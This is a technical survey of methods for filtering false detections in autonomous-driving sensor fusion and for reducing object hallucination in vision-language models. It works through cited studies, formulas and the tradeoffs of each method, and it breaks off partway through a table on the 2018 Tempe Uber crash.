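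Carmakers disagree on how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Tesla dropped radar in 2021, while BMW uses cameras, lidar and radar in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes a simplified version of this system's design. Each type of sensor has its own channel, which tracks objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If not, it requests emergency braking, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it. Because the system counts braking requests, it doesn't have to match bounding boxes from different sensors.

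A separate comfort channel combines all the sensors and handles normal driving. In the production car, the system switches to a safe fallback path when at least two of the single-sensor checks find a violation. One faulty single-sensor channel therefore cannot trigger the fallback alone, but a phantom object in the comfort channel could presumably still slow the car.

If the three channels miss a pedestrian with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their errors are independent, then

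P(vote misses) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Werling and colleagues give an example in which three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. To allow for the limited sample, they estimate the miss rates as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote then misses one pedestrian in about 91,000. Demonstrating this rate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, a hundred times as many as in the example.

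These numbers are illustrative, and the saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. If this happened in one encounter in 10,000, the vote would miss about ten times as many pedestrians as the formula predicts. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues' framework therefore measures each sensor's performance separately for particular situations, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane, and its risk model includes causes of failure that affect several sensors. In their example, the channels are also trained on independent datasets.

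### When one network combines the sensors

Voting requires a separate result from each sensor. Late fusion provides this by running a separate detector for each sensor, and the system then compares the finished lists of detections. If only the lidar list contains a car, the system can identify the disagreement and apply a rule to handle it.

In early fusion, a single network processes the data from both sensors. It may project each lidar point into the camera image, attach the visual features at that spot to the point and then detect objects in the combined data. Other designs merge the two sets of features at a later stage. In either case, training determines how much weight each sensor gets, and the output is one list of objects with no record of whether the camera data alone would have supported each one.

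In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) gave two camera-lidar networks outdated data from one sensor and current data from the other. Both networks lost more accuracy when the lidar data was old, which is indirect evidence that they rely more on lidar than on the camera. For cars, MVXNet's mean average precision on KITTI fell from 84.1 to 9.7 when the lidar scan was one frame old, but barely changed when the camera image was up to five frames old, or about half a second. BEVFusion, tested on nuScenes, fell from 88.8 to about 82 with an old camera image and to 30.5 with an old lidar scan.

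The lidar result partly reflects strict scoring. A car moving at 10 metres per second relative to the sensor travels one metre in the tenth of a second between scans. If its predicted box is 4 metres long and lags one metre behind, the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6, below the 0.7 that KITTI normally requires for cars. The network may therefore have detected the car but failed the threshold because it placed the box where the car was one scan earlier.

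The camera result matters more for hallucinations. MVXNet detected cars about as well when the camera image was half a second old, so it seems to make little use of the image to check the lidar. It might therefore report a lidar phantom even when the image shows an empty road. This would fit the ATLAS benchmark, where a camera-lidar detector accepted lidar phantoms about as often as single-frame lidar detectors did.

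A camera that has little influence on a fusion network's detections in normal driving can still make the network vulnerable to attack. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks that manipulate only the camera input to camera-lidar networks.

### Verifying lidar boxes with a camera

*VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) keeps its lidar and camera detectors separate. Its lidar detectors find and locate cars better than its camera detectors but also report many false ones, so VaLID uses the camera to decide which lidar detections to keep.

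The system projects each lidar box into the image and matches it with a camera box if their IoU is at least 0.5. This threshold is lower than KITTI's 0.7 because camera boxes are often imprecise. A small neural network then receives the position, size and confidence score of both boxes, along with their IoU. If no camera box matches, the camera values are zero. The network can still accept the lidar box, so a missing camera detection counts as evidence against the object but doesn't automatically remove it.

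To protect real cars, training penalises the rejection of a correct box ten times as heavily as the acceptance of a false one. If a share p of the boxes with similar inputs is correct, this weighting pushes the network's output towards

output = 10p / (10p + 1 − p)

The output passes 0.5 as soon as p exceeds 1/11. A box with only a 10% chance of being correct would get an output of 0.53, so a cut-off of 0.5 would keep it. The system then multiplies the lidar confidence by the output, which would lower a score of 0.8 to 0.42. A later threshold could still remove the box.

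Vats and colleagues trained and tested the network on separate parts of 3,769 KITTI images. They combined two lidar detectors, PV-RCNN and TED-S, with three camera detectors. The table shows the results for KITTI's hard setting, which includes heavily occluded cars.

| Lidar detector | Camera detector | False positives removed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | MonoDETR | 2,536 of 3,620 (70%) | 84 of 5,364 (1.6%) |
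| PV-RCNN | YOLO-NAS | 2,655 (73%) | 86 (1.6%) |
| PV-RCNN | Grounding DINO | 2,683 (74%) | 93 (1.7%) |
| TED-S | MonoDETR | 1,249 of 1,848 (68%) | 215 of 5,425 (4.0%) |
| TED-S | YOLO-NAS | 820 (44%) | 45 (0.8%) |
| TED-S | Grounding DINO | 979 (53%) | 66 (1.2%) |

VaLID removed an average of 63.9% of false positives across its versions, including those with two camera detectors. In the easy setting, it lost at most five of 1,433 correct detections with PV-RCNN and none with TED-S. In the hard setting, the losses depended on which detectors were paired. With TED-S, MonoDETR removed about six false positives for each correct detection lost, while YOLO-NAS removed 18.

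YOLO-NAS and Grounding DINO are general-purpose detectors not specifically trained on KITTI. They found fewer cars than MonoDETR, which was trained on it, but were about as useful for verification. This makes the method easier to apply, although each new pair of detectors requires retraining the small network.

The 63.9% covers all false positives, including badly placed boxes around real cars, so VaLID may have deleted some of those as well as hallucinations. In the hard setting, PV-RCNN's average precision for boxes in the image, where errors in distance matter less, fell from 94.1% to about 93% with every camera combination, which suggests that it did. With TED-S, average precision rose slightly, so the evidence is mixed.

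VaLID also can't restore a car that the lidar detector missed. Vats and colleagues expect VaLID to work less well with camera detectors that report few objects.

### Comparing overlapping cameras

Cameras with overlapping views can be checked against each other. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for driving networks that turn sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. These networks don't necessarily output a list of objects, so there may be no bounding boxes to compare.

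They first showed in a simulator that such networks need protection. Transfuser, which combines cameras and lidar, had a driving score of 100 on a 1.1-kilometre route. The score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. It fell to between 1 and 60, depending on the settings, when the researchers added ghost objects to the camera images, and to 0.13 when they blurred the images continuously. The lidar data was intact throughout but did not prevent the failures. The scores all come from one route, and some weaker attacks lowered them more than stronger ones did.

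AD² receives images from the left, centre and right cameras at two moments, 0.05 seconds apart. A network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. Finally, AD² classifies the current images as normal or as one of three types of manipulation: ghost objects, blur or electromagnetic interference.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. CyberDet, an earlier detector without AD²'s comparison modules, reached 98.1%. Most of the manipulations therefore seem recognisable from traces in the images, and comparing cameras may add only a little. The test also used the same three types of manipulation as AD²'s training, and Sahu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

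Even with no false alarms among the test's 1,780 normal samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, or two a minute at 20 frames a second. AD² also classifies the images as a whole, so it can warn the car but can't identify which object is false. Sahu and colleagues did not test it on ordinary hallucinations, such as a poster that a detector mistakes for a pedestrian. All the cameras show the same poster, so their views would be consistent.

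### Real objects that only one sensor detects

A rule that requires sensors to agree deletes real objects that only one sensor can detect. On an unlit road, lidar may detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

A system can give a missed detection less weight when a miss is likely, as Boschmann and colleagues did for distant cars. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is real are 9 to 1 based on lidar, and the camera has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the camera detects 90% of pedestrians in daylight, its failure to detect this one multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95, which lowers the probability from 90% to 49%. If it detects only 30% at night, a miss multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.95, which lowers the probability only to 87%. The system would need to know the camera's detection rate in the current conditions, and a dirty lens or glare could make that estimate wrong.

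### Calibration and timing errors

To compare positions, a system has to know exactly how its sensors are aligned. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault can shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally.

A slight camera misalignment can prevent the camera and lidar boxes for a real car from matching. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns sideways by one degree, objects near the centre of its image shift by about 17 pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide appears 180 pixels wide at 10 metres, so its lidar and camera boxes still have an IoU of 0.82. At 40 metres the car is only 45 pixels wide, and the IoU falls to 0.44, below VaLID's matching threshold. A strict agreement rule would therefore delete distant cars first. The system could detect the fault by monitoring the boxes of nearby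 cars, which would all be offset in the same direction.

Timing errors have a similar effect. Sensors record at different moments, so the system pairs images and scans whose timestamps are close together. Software faults can freeze or delay a data stream, and an attacker with access to the car's internal network can falsify the stream's timing. In a simulation by Shahriar and colleagues, outdated lidar data made a car running Autoware brake for a vehicle that had already passed. In another run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and collided with it.

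Shahriar and colleagues also built a detector for such mismatches. It compares learned summaries of the camera and lidar data over three successive pairs and flags unusual differences. With a constant delay, it gave a manipulated sample a higher anomaly score than a normal one about 97% of the time on KITTI and 99% on nuScenes. With random delays, the figures fell to 92% and 88% because some pairs still happened to match. They also recommend cryptographically signed timestamps, which would be harder to falsify. They did not test the attack on a physical vehicle.

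### When two sensors report the same phantom

Sensors can agree on an object that isn't there even without a fault or an attack. A window may reflect a pedestrian to both the camera and the lidar, and the reflection appears in the same direction for both. If both detectors report a person, the false detection passes the consistency check.

A camera's inability to measure distance creates another gap. Suppose a real car is 40 metres ahead, and the lidar detector reports a false car 30 metres ahead in the same direction. In the image, the real car's box is three quarters as wide and three quarters as high as the false one's, so if it lies inside the false box, their IoU is 0.75² ≈ 0.56. That is enough for a match in VaLID, although its network could still reject the box. The real car's camera detection would then support the false lidar detection. Khan and colleagues describe earlier "frustum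 attacks" in which a false lidar object also stays consistent with the camera image. (A frustum is the widening region of space that a camera box covers.)

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven of the studies examine attacks on systems that combine sensors, and few of those manipulate several sensors in a coordinated way. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the cost of the equipment and the difficulty of synchronising it. They also criticise studies that recommend adding sensors as a defence without testing whether this would stop the attack.

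Two of the reviewers, Khan and Hasan (2026), examined coordinated manipulation in *Cross-Modal Phantom* by digitally adding a matching false object to the camera image and lidar scan of each of 400 KITTI scenes, at distances of 20 to 40 metres. The system reported the object with a confidence above 0.5 in 342 scenes, an attack success rate of 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

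This figure applies to one early-fusion system, which the paper describes as adding image features to lidar points and passing the result to the detector PointPillars. It doesn't show how much the false camera image contributed, because Khan and Hasan report no comparison in which they altered only one sensor. PointPillars normally uses lidar alone, and Sun and colleagues had already fooled lidar detectors with false points alone. Khan and Hasan also did not test late fusion or produce the false signals with physical equipment.

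The test did not include radar, but adding it might not stop a phantom that both the camera and the lidar report. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the system would accept the phantom even if the radar correctly detected nothing. Requiring all three sensors to agree would reject the phantom, but at the error rates in the voting table it would also miss 27% of real objects.

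## Repeated answers and outside checks in vision-language models

A vision-language model that describes a street in prose normally returns no bounding boxes or object tracks, so a system can't check overlap, shape or motion. The system can still ask the model again and compare the answers, or use another program to look for the objects named in the text.

### How a caption comes to name an absent object

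The model first converts the image into vectors, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every possible next token it computes a raw score, the logit, from the image, the question and the text so far. It turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) / Σ e^(logit), summed over all possible tokens

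Suppose a model captioning a photo has written "A woman waits at the crossing with a". If "bicycle" has a logit of 3, "pushchair" has 2 and nothing else comes close, the model writes "bicycle" 73% of the time and "pushchair" 27% of the time. The image determines which word has the higher logit when the photo is sharp, but when it is dark or blurred, the difference may come mostly from how such sentences usually continue.

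Each word a vision-language model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a false object can lead to others. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that captions mention more false objects and fewer real ones towards the end. When they removed the false objects from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer false objects.

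A model that describes an object that isn't in the image will often deny the object is there when asked directly. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant, then answered "no" when asked whether the image contained either. The team checked the answers to 100 short questions by hand for each of two models. LLaVA-1.5 was right 94% of the time when it said an object was absent and 97% of the time when it said one was present. Some of the 100 questions were about colours or positions, so each figure is based on fewer than 100 answers.

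### Counting false objects in text

The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the photo:

CHAIRi = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

If one caption correctly names a car and a bus but invents a bench, and another correctly names a dog and a ball, CHAIRi (the share of named objects that are false) is 1/5 and CHAIRs (the share of captions with a false object) is 1/2. CHAIRs depends heavily on caption length. If each mention has an independent 5% chance of being false, 14% of captions with three objects contain an error, compared with 54% of captions with 15. A model can improve its score by naming fewer objects, so CHAIRs should be reported alongside a count of the real objects the captions include.

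POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether there is a chair in the image. Half of the questions are about absent objects. POPE has three settings for choosing these objects: at random, from the most common objects ("popular"), or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the photo ("adversarial"). *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 90.3% of questions correctly in the random setting, 84.8% in the popular setting and 79.9% in the adversarial setting. The ten-point drop from random to adversarial is consistent with context misleading the model, as it seems to have misled the bicycle detectors. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

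A score for single answers also doesn't show how often a model contradicts itself. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% correctly every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question. It fails the stricter test on 15% of questions but can be wrong every time on at most 3%, so on at least 12% it must be right on some tries or variants and wrong on others. Repeated answers can expose such errors, but asking the identical question again won't expose an error that depends on its wording.

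### Voting over repeated answers

A system can vote on objects by sampling several descriptions of the same image. It extracts the nouns, maps synonyms to a common name, counts how many descriptions mention each object, and keeps the objects whose counts reach a threshold. The table shows a made-up example with five descriptions of a street crossing, in which an object is kept if at least three descriptions mention it.

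| Object | Words used | Descriptions | In the photo? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | car, sedan | 5 | yes | kept |
| Traffic light | traffic light, signal | 5 | no | kept |
| Person | woman, pedestrian | 4 | yes | kept |
| Truck | truck, lorry | 3 | yes | kept |
| Dog | dog | 1 | yes | deleted |
| Bicycle | bicycle | 1 | no | deleted |

If synonyms weren't merged before voting, the three votes for the truck would be split between "truck" and "lorry", and the truck would be rejected. The hallucinated traffic light still passes the vote because crossings usually have one, so the model makes the same mistake every time. Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they share some of the same errors.

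Using captions as votes creates a problem that object detectors don't have. A detector looks for every class on its list, so a missing detection counts as a vote against the object. A caption may leave out a dog just because captions rarely list everything. A fairer method would collect every object named in any description, ask the model a yes-or-no question about each one several times, and count those answers.

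Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) tested a coarser version of the vote on traffic scenes in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*. They asked three older models to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime photos from nuScenes, repeating each object's name as often as the object appeared.

| Model | Fully correct lists | Surplus objects | Missed objects |
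|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |

The study reports hallucination rates of 73%, 51% and 41%, but it counts every mismatch as a hallucination, including missed objects and wrong totals. For GPT-4o, 93% of the errors were missed objects. Even the surplus objects were not necessarily invented, because the models were instructed to ignore people on pavements, and any real pedestrian they listed there would count as surplus.

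For the consistency check, LLaVA produced five lists per photo, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four supported the first. The check accepted the first list if the average support was above 0.5, meaning at least three of the four others supported it. It accepted only 62 of 1,000 lists. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues count 57 of these as correct, for a precision of 92%. They also count 633 of the rejected lists as correct, for a total of 690, but LLaVA got only 78 lists fully right in the main test. The two counts can't use the same standard, so the precision is hard to interpret.

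The low acceptance rate may come from judging whole lists, because a disagreement about one distant car can cause an otherwise correct list to be rejected. Voting on each object separately would keep the cars that appear in all five lists. Speed is another obstacle, since each response took about six seconds on average.

### Picking the caption closest to the others

Voting on whole answers works for multiple-choice questions, where identical answers are easy to count, but fails for free-form descriptions. "A white car is parked on the right" and "on the right stands a parked white car" mean the same thing, but exact matching counts them as different answers with one vote each.

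Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compare meanings instead. A language network converts each caption into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The method then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the directions the vectors have in common and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length they explain. It keeps just enough directions to explain 95% and rebuilds each vector from those. The part it can't rebuild gives the caption's score:

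score of caption i = length of (vector i − rebuilt vector i)

The system outputs the caption with the lowest score. Suppose four captions were represented by only two numbers each, three by (1, 0.1) and one by (1, −0.3). The direction (1, 0) accounts for 4 / 4.12 ≈ 97% of the total, so the method keeps only that direction. The first three captions score 0.1 and the fourth ranks last with 0.3.

The 95% rule can also hide an outlier. If the vectors were (1, 0.3) three times and (1, −0.9) once, the first direction would explain only 79%, so the method would have to keep the second direction too, and all four captions would score zero. The effect is less extreme with longer vectors and more captions, but a very unusual caption could still add its own direction and look reliable.

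Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 nuScenes images, which they shrank to about 400 by 300 pixels to provoke more errors. They used three small models and counted how often the chosen caption had no hallucinations, a category that included wrong colours and positions.

| Method | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caption | 71% | 80% | 71% |
| Best-scoring of ten captions from the same model | 78% | 81% | 73% |
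| Debate among the three models, led by this one | 82% | 79% | 81% |

Choosing among captions from all three models reached 87%, 7 to 16 percentage points better than a single caption. The 19% improvement in the paper's abstract does not follow from these numbers. With 300 images, the gains of one or two points for LLaVA and Qwen on their own could easily be chance. Mixing models probably helped because errors differed more between models than within one model.

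It is less clear that the score measures hallucination. In one published example, two captions from Qwen2-VL score 0.086 and 0.058, though they differ only in that the first says "street scene" and the second says "street". The test also doesn't record how many real objects the chosen captions mention, so a vague caption saying only that cars are parked along a street would count as a success. Long and colleagues point out that the method can't correct an object that all the models invent. The method takes 0.84 seconds per scene, which is less than half as long as the debates but long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel 26 metres.

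### Disturbing the image in opposite directions

CORAL, from Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tests each object by how its logit reacts to changes in the image. It makes two altered versions of the visual input, adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. It then measures how far the object's logit falls in each case:

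Δ⁺ = logit with the original image − logit with the noise added

Δ⁻ = logit with the original image − logit with the noise subtracted

score = |Δ⁺ + Δ⁻| − |Δ⁺ − Δ⁻|

If the model bases "fork" on the image, both disturbances should lower its logit. With drops of 2.0 and 1.6, the score is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. If "shrimp" comes from language habits, its logit should change randomly. With changes of 0.5 and −0.7, the score is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0.

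CORAL assumes that false objects are as likely to score above zero as below it. The number of strongly negative scores then indicates how many false objects are hiding among the strongly positive ones. For a cut-off s,

estimated false share = number of scores at or below −s / number of scores at or above s

CORAL uses the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is no more than 10% and keeps the objects that score above it. Suppose the answer lists a fork (score 3.2), broccoli (2.5), a carrot (1.8) and shrimp (−1.0). The estimate is 1/3 at a cut-off of 1.0, which is too high. Just above 1.0, the estimate falls to zero, so CORAL keeps the three real objects and drops the shrimp.

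With so few objects, the rule can't guarantee the 10% limit. If the shrimp scores +1.0, there are no negative scores, and CORAL keeps all four objects. Under the method's symmetry assumption, this happens half the time, so the expected false share is half of 25%, or 12.5%. Liu and colleagues describe the symmetry as a working assumption that the noise does not guarantee. The score also ignores whether the logit rises or falls. An object whose logit rises under both disturbances gets the same high score as one whose logit falls, although a word that becomes more likely as the image gets worse probably depends little on the image.

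Liu and colleagues tested CORAL with POPE questions on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Absent objects | False share, before → after | Real objects kept, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.4% → 7.4% | 75% → 91% | 86.4% → 92.1% |
| Popular | 9.4% → 6.8% | 69% → 88% | 83.7% → 90.6% |
| Adversarial | 9.7% → 7.6% | 53% → 87% | 82.7% → 91.0% |

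The unmodified models already met the 10% target, so most of the reported gain comes from identifying more real objects. A filter that only deletes objects can't do this, so CORAL must also turn some "no" answers into "yes", though it isn't clear from the selection rule how this happens.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. When half the questions are about present objects, a model must recognise at least 65% of those objects to reach 82.7% accuracy, but the table gives 53%. For LLaVA-OneVision with random absent objects, Liu and colleagues report a false share of 6.9% per image after CORAL but a precision of 88%, which means that 12% of all "yes" answers were wrong. The accuracy gains are substantial if they hold up, but the claim to control the false share needs a clearer test.

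CORAL adds little delay, at about 50 milliseconds per token, slightly less than the three methods it was compared with. It needs access to the logits, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Training a model on its own contradictions

Questioning a model about every caption it writes requires extra computation each time. Han and colleagues instead check captions only during training. The model writes three detailed captions for an image, and a program extracts the objects they mention. The same model then answers a yes-or-no question about each object, and every "no" counts against the caption that mentioned it. Two captions with different counts form a training pair, in which the one with fewer "no" answers is preferred and the other is rejected.

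The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a caption, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls as training makes A more likely relative to B.

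The benefit varied widely between models. The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination on two caption tests.

| Model | Object HalBench, before → after | AMBER, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6% → 4.7% | 36.4% → 10.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 17.3% → 4.9% | 49.5% → 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.1% → 11.5% | 26.6% → 25.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three models, hardly improved on the AMBER benchmark. This may be because a better model contradicts itself less often, which leaves fewer useful pairs, but Han and colleagues don't test this explanation. The large gains for LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to how much the method would help a model from late 2026.

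Counting "no" answers also favors short captions. A caption with one doubtful object out of three ranks above one with two out of eight, even though the second has a smaller share of doubtful objects. Han and colleagues tried ranking captions by that share instead, but hallucinations fell less. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's captions covered 50.2% of the real objects after training, down slightly from 51.4%, while LLaVA-NeXT's coverage fell from 63.1% to 59.7%. When the team required the preferred caption to make at least as many claims as the rejected one, LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose to 57.8%, but 25.9% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 10.3% without this requirement.

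An object that the model both describes and confirms never produces a contradiction. The training therefore can't correct it.

### Confirming named objects with a detector

A separate object detector can supply evidence that doesn't come from the vision-language model. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any text, such as "handbag", and returns the boxes that match it best, each with a score. But it returns a best match even when the object is absent, and the score can change with the wording.

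Ren and colleagues therefore query the detector OWL-ViT four times for each object, for example with "handbag", "a photo of handbag", "an image containing handbag" and "handbag in the scene". Their method, Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification, averages the four best scores and then checks whether the best boxes fall in the same place. It groups boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and examines the largest group:

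location score = share of queries in the group · average IoU within the group · average lead

final score = √(average detector score · location score)

The lead compares the best box with the runner-up for the same query. It is 0.5 when they tie and approaches 1 when the best box is far ahead. Suppose a real dog has an average detector score of 0.5, four boxes that all overlap with an average IoU of 0.9, and a lead of 0.8. Its location score is 0.72 and its final score is 0.6. A hallucinated handbag might have an average detector score of 0.25, only two overlapping boxes with an IoU of 0.6, and a lead of 0.6. Its location score is 0.18 and its final score is 0.21. The system removes an object from the caption if its final score is below a threshold.

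On 500 photos, the check reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a false object from 49.4% to 32.8%, and the share of object mentions that were false from 13.8% to 8.2%. For mPLUG-Owl2, another older model, the share of captions with a false object fell from 60.0% to 36.0%. Deleting the same number of objects at random from LLaVA's captions lowered its share of captions with a false object to 43.4%, so more than a third of LLaVA's improvement on this measure could have come from shorter captions alone.

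The published counts imply that the check also deleted many real objects. LLaVA's captions named 1,158 real objects, 373 false ones, and 38 that the team could not classify clearly. The check deleted 464 of these. Afterwards, 164 captions still contained a false object, so at least 164 false objects remained. Even if all 38 unclear objects were false, the check removed at most 373 + 38 − 164 = 247 false objects. At least 217 of the deleted objects were therefore real, or about 19% of all the real objects that the captions had named.

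A similar trade-off appears with yes-or-no questions, where the detector's evidence shifts the model's own answer towards "yes" or "no" without replacing it. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% in the adversarial setting but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% when the absent objects were chosen at random. Giving the detector more influence made the model reject more real objects. In one adversarial test, LLaVA recognised 84.9% of real objects at a moderate setting and 72.1% at the strongest.

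Ren and colleagues expect the check to be less reliable for small or hidden objects and for several objects of one kind. In a photo of six cars, the four queries may pick different cars, and the best box may score only slightly higher than the next. Both effects lower the consistency score even though the cars are real, which would be a serious problem in traffic. The check adds only 0.37 seconds to the 2.36 seconds that LLaVA needs for a caption.

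Peng and colleagues' method, SENTINEL, uses detectors to prepare training data, so it adds no delay when the trained model runs. During data preparation, the model proposes several versions of the next sentence in a caption. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, then check the image for every object each version mentions. SENTINEL labels an object as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does, and ignores it if they disagree. It pairs a sentence that contains hallucinated objects with one that doesn't for training, and adds the hallucination-free sentence to the caption before the model proposes the next one.

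Training on labels from both detectors reduced hallucinations more than training on labels from either one alone. Requiring agreement does less harm here than in a car, because an object that only one detector finds is left out of the training data rather than missed on the road. It also helped to use training captions that continued from sentences without hallucinations. With these captions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers containing a hallucination on Object HalBench fell from 52.7% to 4.3%, compared with 14.3% when the captions continued from hallucinated sentences.

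The outside evidence did not produce a clearly better model than self-questioning. Han and colleagues reached 4.7% on the same test with the same model, and their 10.3% on AMBER is lower than SENTINEL's 14.6%. But SENTINEL used 8,600 training pairs, compared with about 46,600 for Han and colleagues. Peng and colleagues report that general abilities held steady or improved slightly on four other tests.

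### When the answer is yes in every frame

With video, a system can ask a model the same question about successive frames and apply an M-of-N rule to the answers. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) collected frame-by-frame answers that such a rule could use, but did not apply one. The study sampled one frame per second from 950 surveillance videos of 13 kinds of crime and asked four models whether each frame showed the crime in question. Three wordings of the question gave 2,850 combinations of video and prompt. In 2,032 of them, InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, answered yes for at least 95% of the frames.

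These answers can't all count as hallucinations. Every video is labelled as containing the crime, so some of the answers are right. The question is also about an activity, so a model that wrongly reports a fight in a crowded station hasn't necessarily invented an object. To find out how many of the answers were wrong, Cavasin and colleagues labelled 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand, and they asked about all 13 crimes in 50 videos that contained none.

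| Model | Combinations with at least 95% yes | Yes when the crime is visible | Yes when it is not visible | Yes in videos without crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 123 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 880 | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 2,032 | 95% | 82% | 42% |

InstructBLIP's answers are therefore weak evidence of what an individual frame shows. In the crime videos, it answered yes almost as often when the crime was out of sight as when it was visible. The lower rate in ordinary videos may again reflect context. A robbery is plausible at a shop counter even before anything happens, whereas many of the 13 crimes would be implausible in any given ordinary scene.

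A majority vote would make InstructBLIP worse. If it wrongly answers yes in 82% of frames and the errors are independent, a 3-of-5 vote would produce the false answer 96% of the time, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL, the same rule would cut false answers from 6% to 0.2% but also correct detections from 25% to 11%. Neighbouring frames from a fixed surveillance camera look similar, so the real reduction in false answers would probably be smaller.

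## Real objects missed or seen late

Every filter described so far can also remove real objects, and many delay the detection of those they keep. The harm depends largely on the car's speed and on how the system handles uncertain detections.

### The cost of waiting

A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 3 metres between frames if its detector runs ten times a second. If its tracker confirms an object at the third detection, confirmation comes at least 0.2 seconds and 6 metres after the first. Each missed detection adds another frame. If the detector finds the object in each frame with probability p, and the tracker keeps counting until it has three detections, the average wait after the first is

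wait in frames = 2 / p

When p is 0.9, the wait is 2.2 frames, or 6.7 metres. For a small, distant pedestrian with a p of 0.5, it is 4 frames, or 12 metres.

Six metres can decide how a crash ends, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 64 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If it would have stopped just short of a pedestrian but starts braking 6 metres too late, then

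impact speed = √(2 · deceleration · lost distance) = √(2 · 7 · 6) ≈ 9.2 metres per second

That is about 20 mph. The same delay does no harm when the car first detects a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. It matters most for objects that come into view late, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

A camera running at 30 frames a second shortens the wait for the third detection to 0.07 seconds, but makes the votes less independent. The total delay also includes computing time. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) puts the usual limit for total delay in automated driving at 0.1 seconds, half the time three detections take at ten frames a second.

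### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

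| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | standing still or along the next lane |
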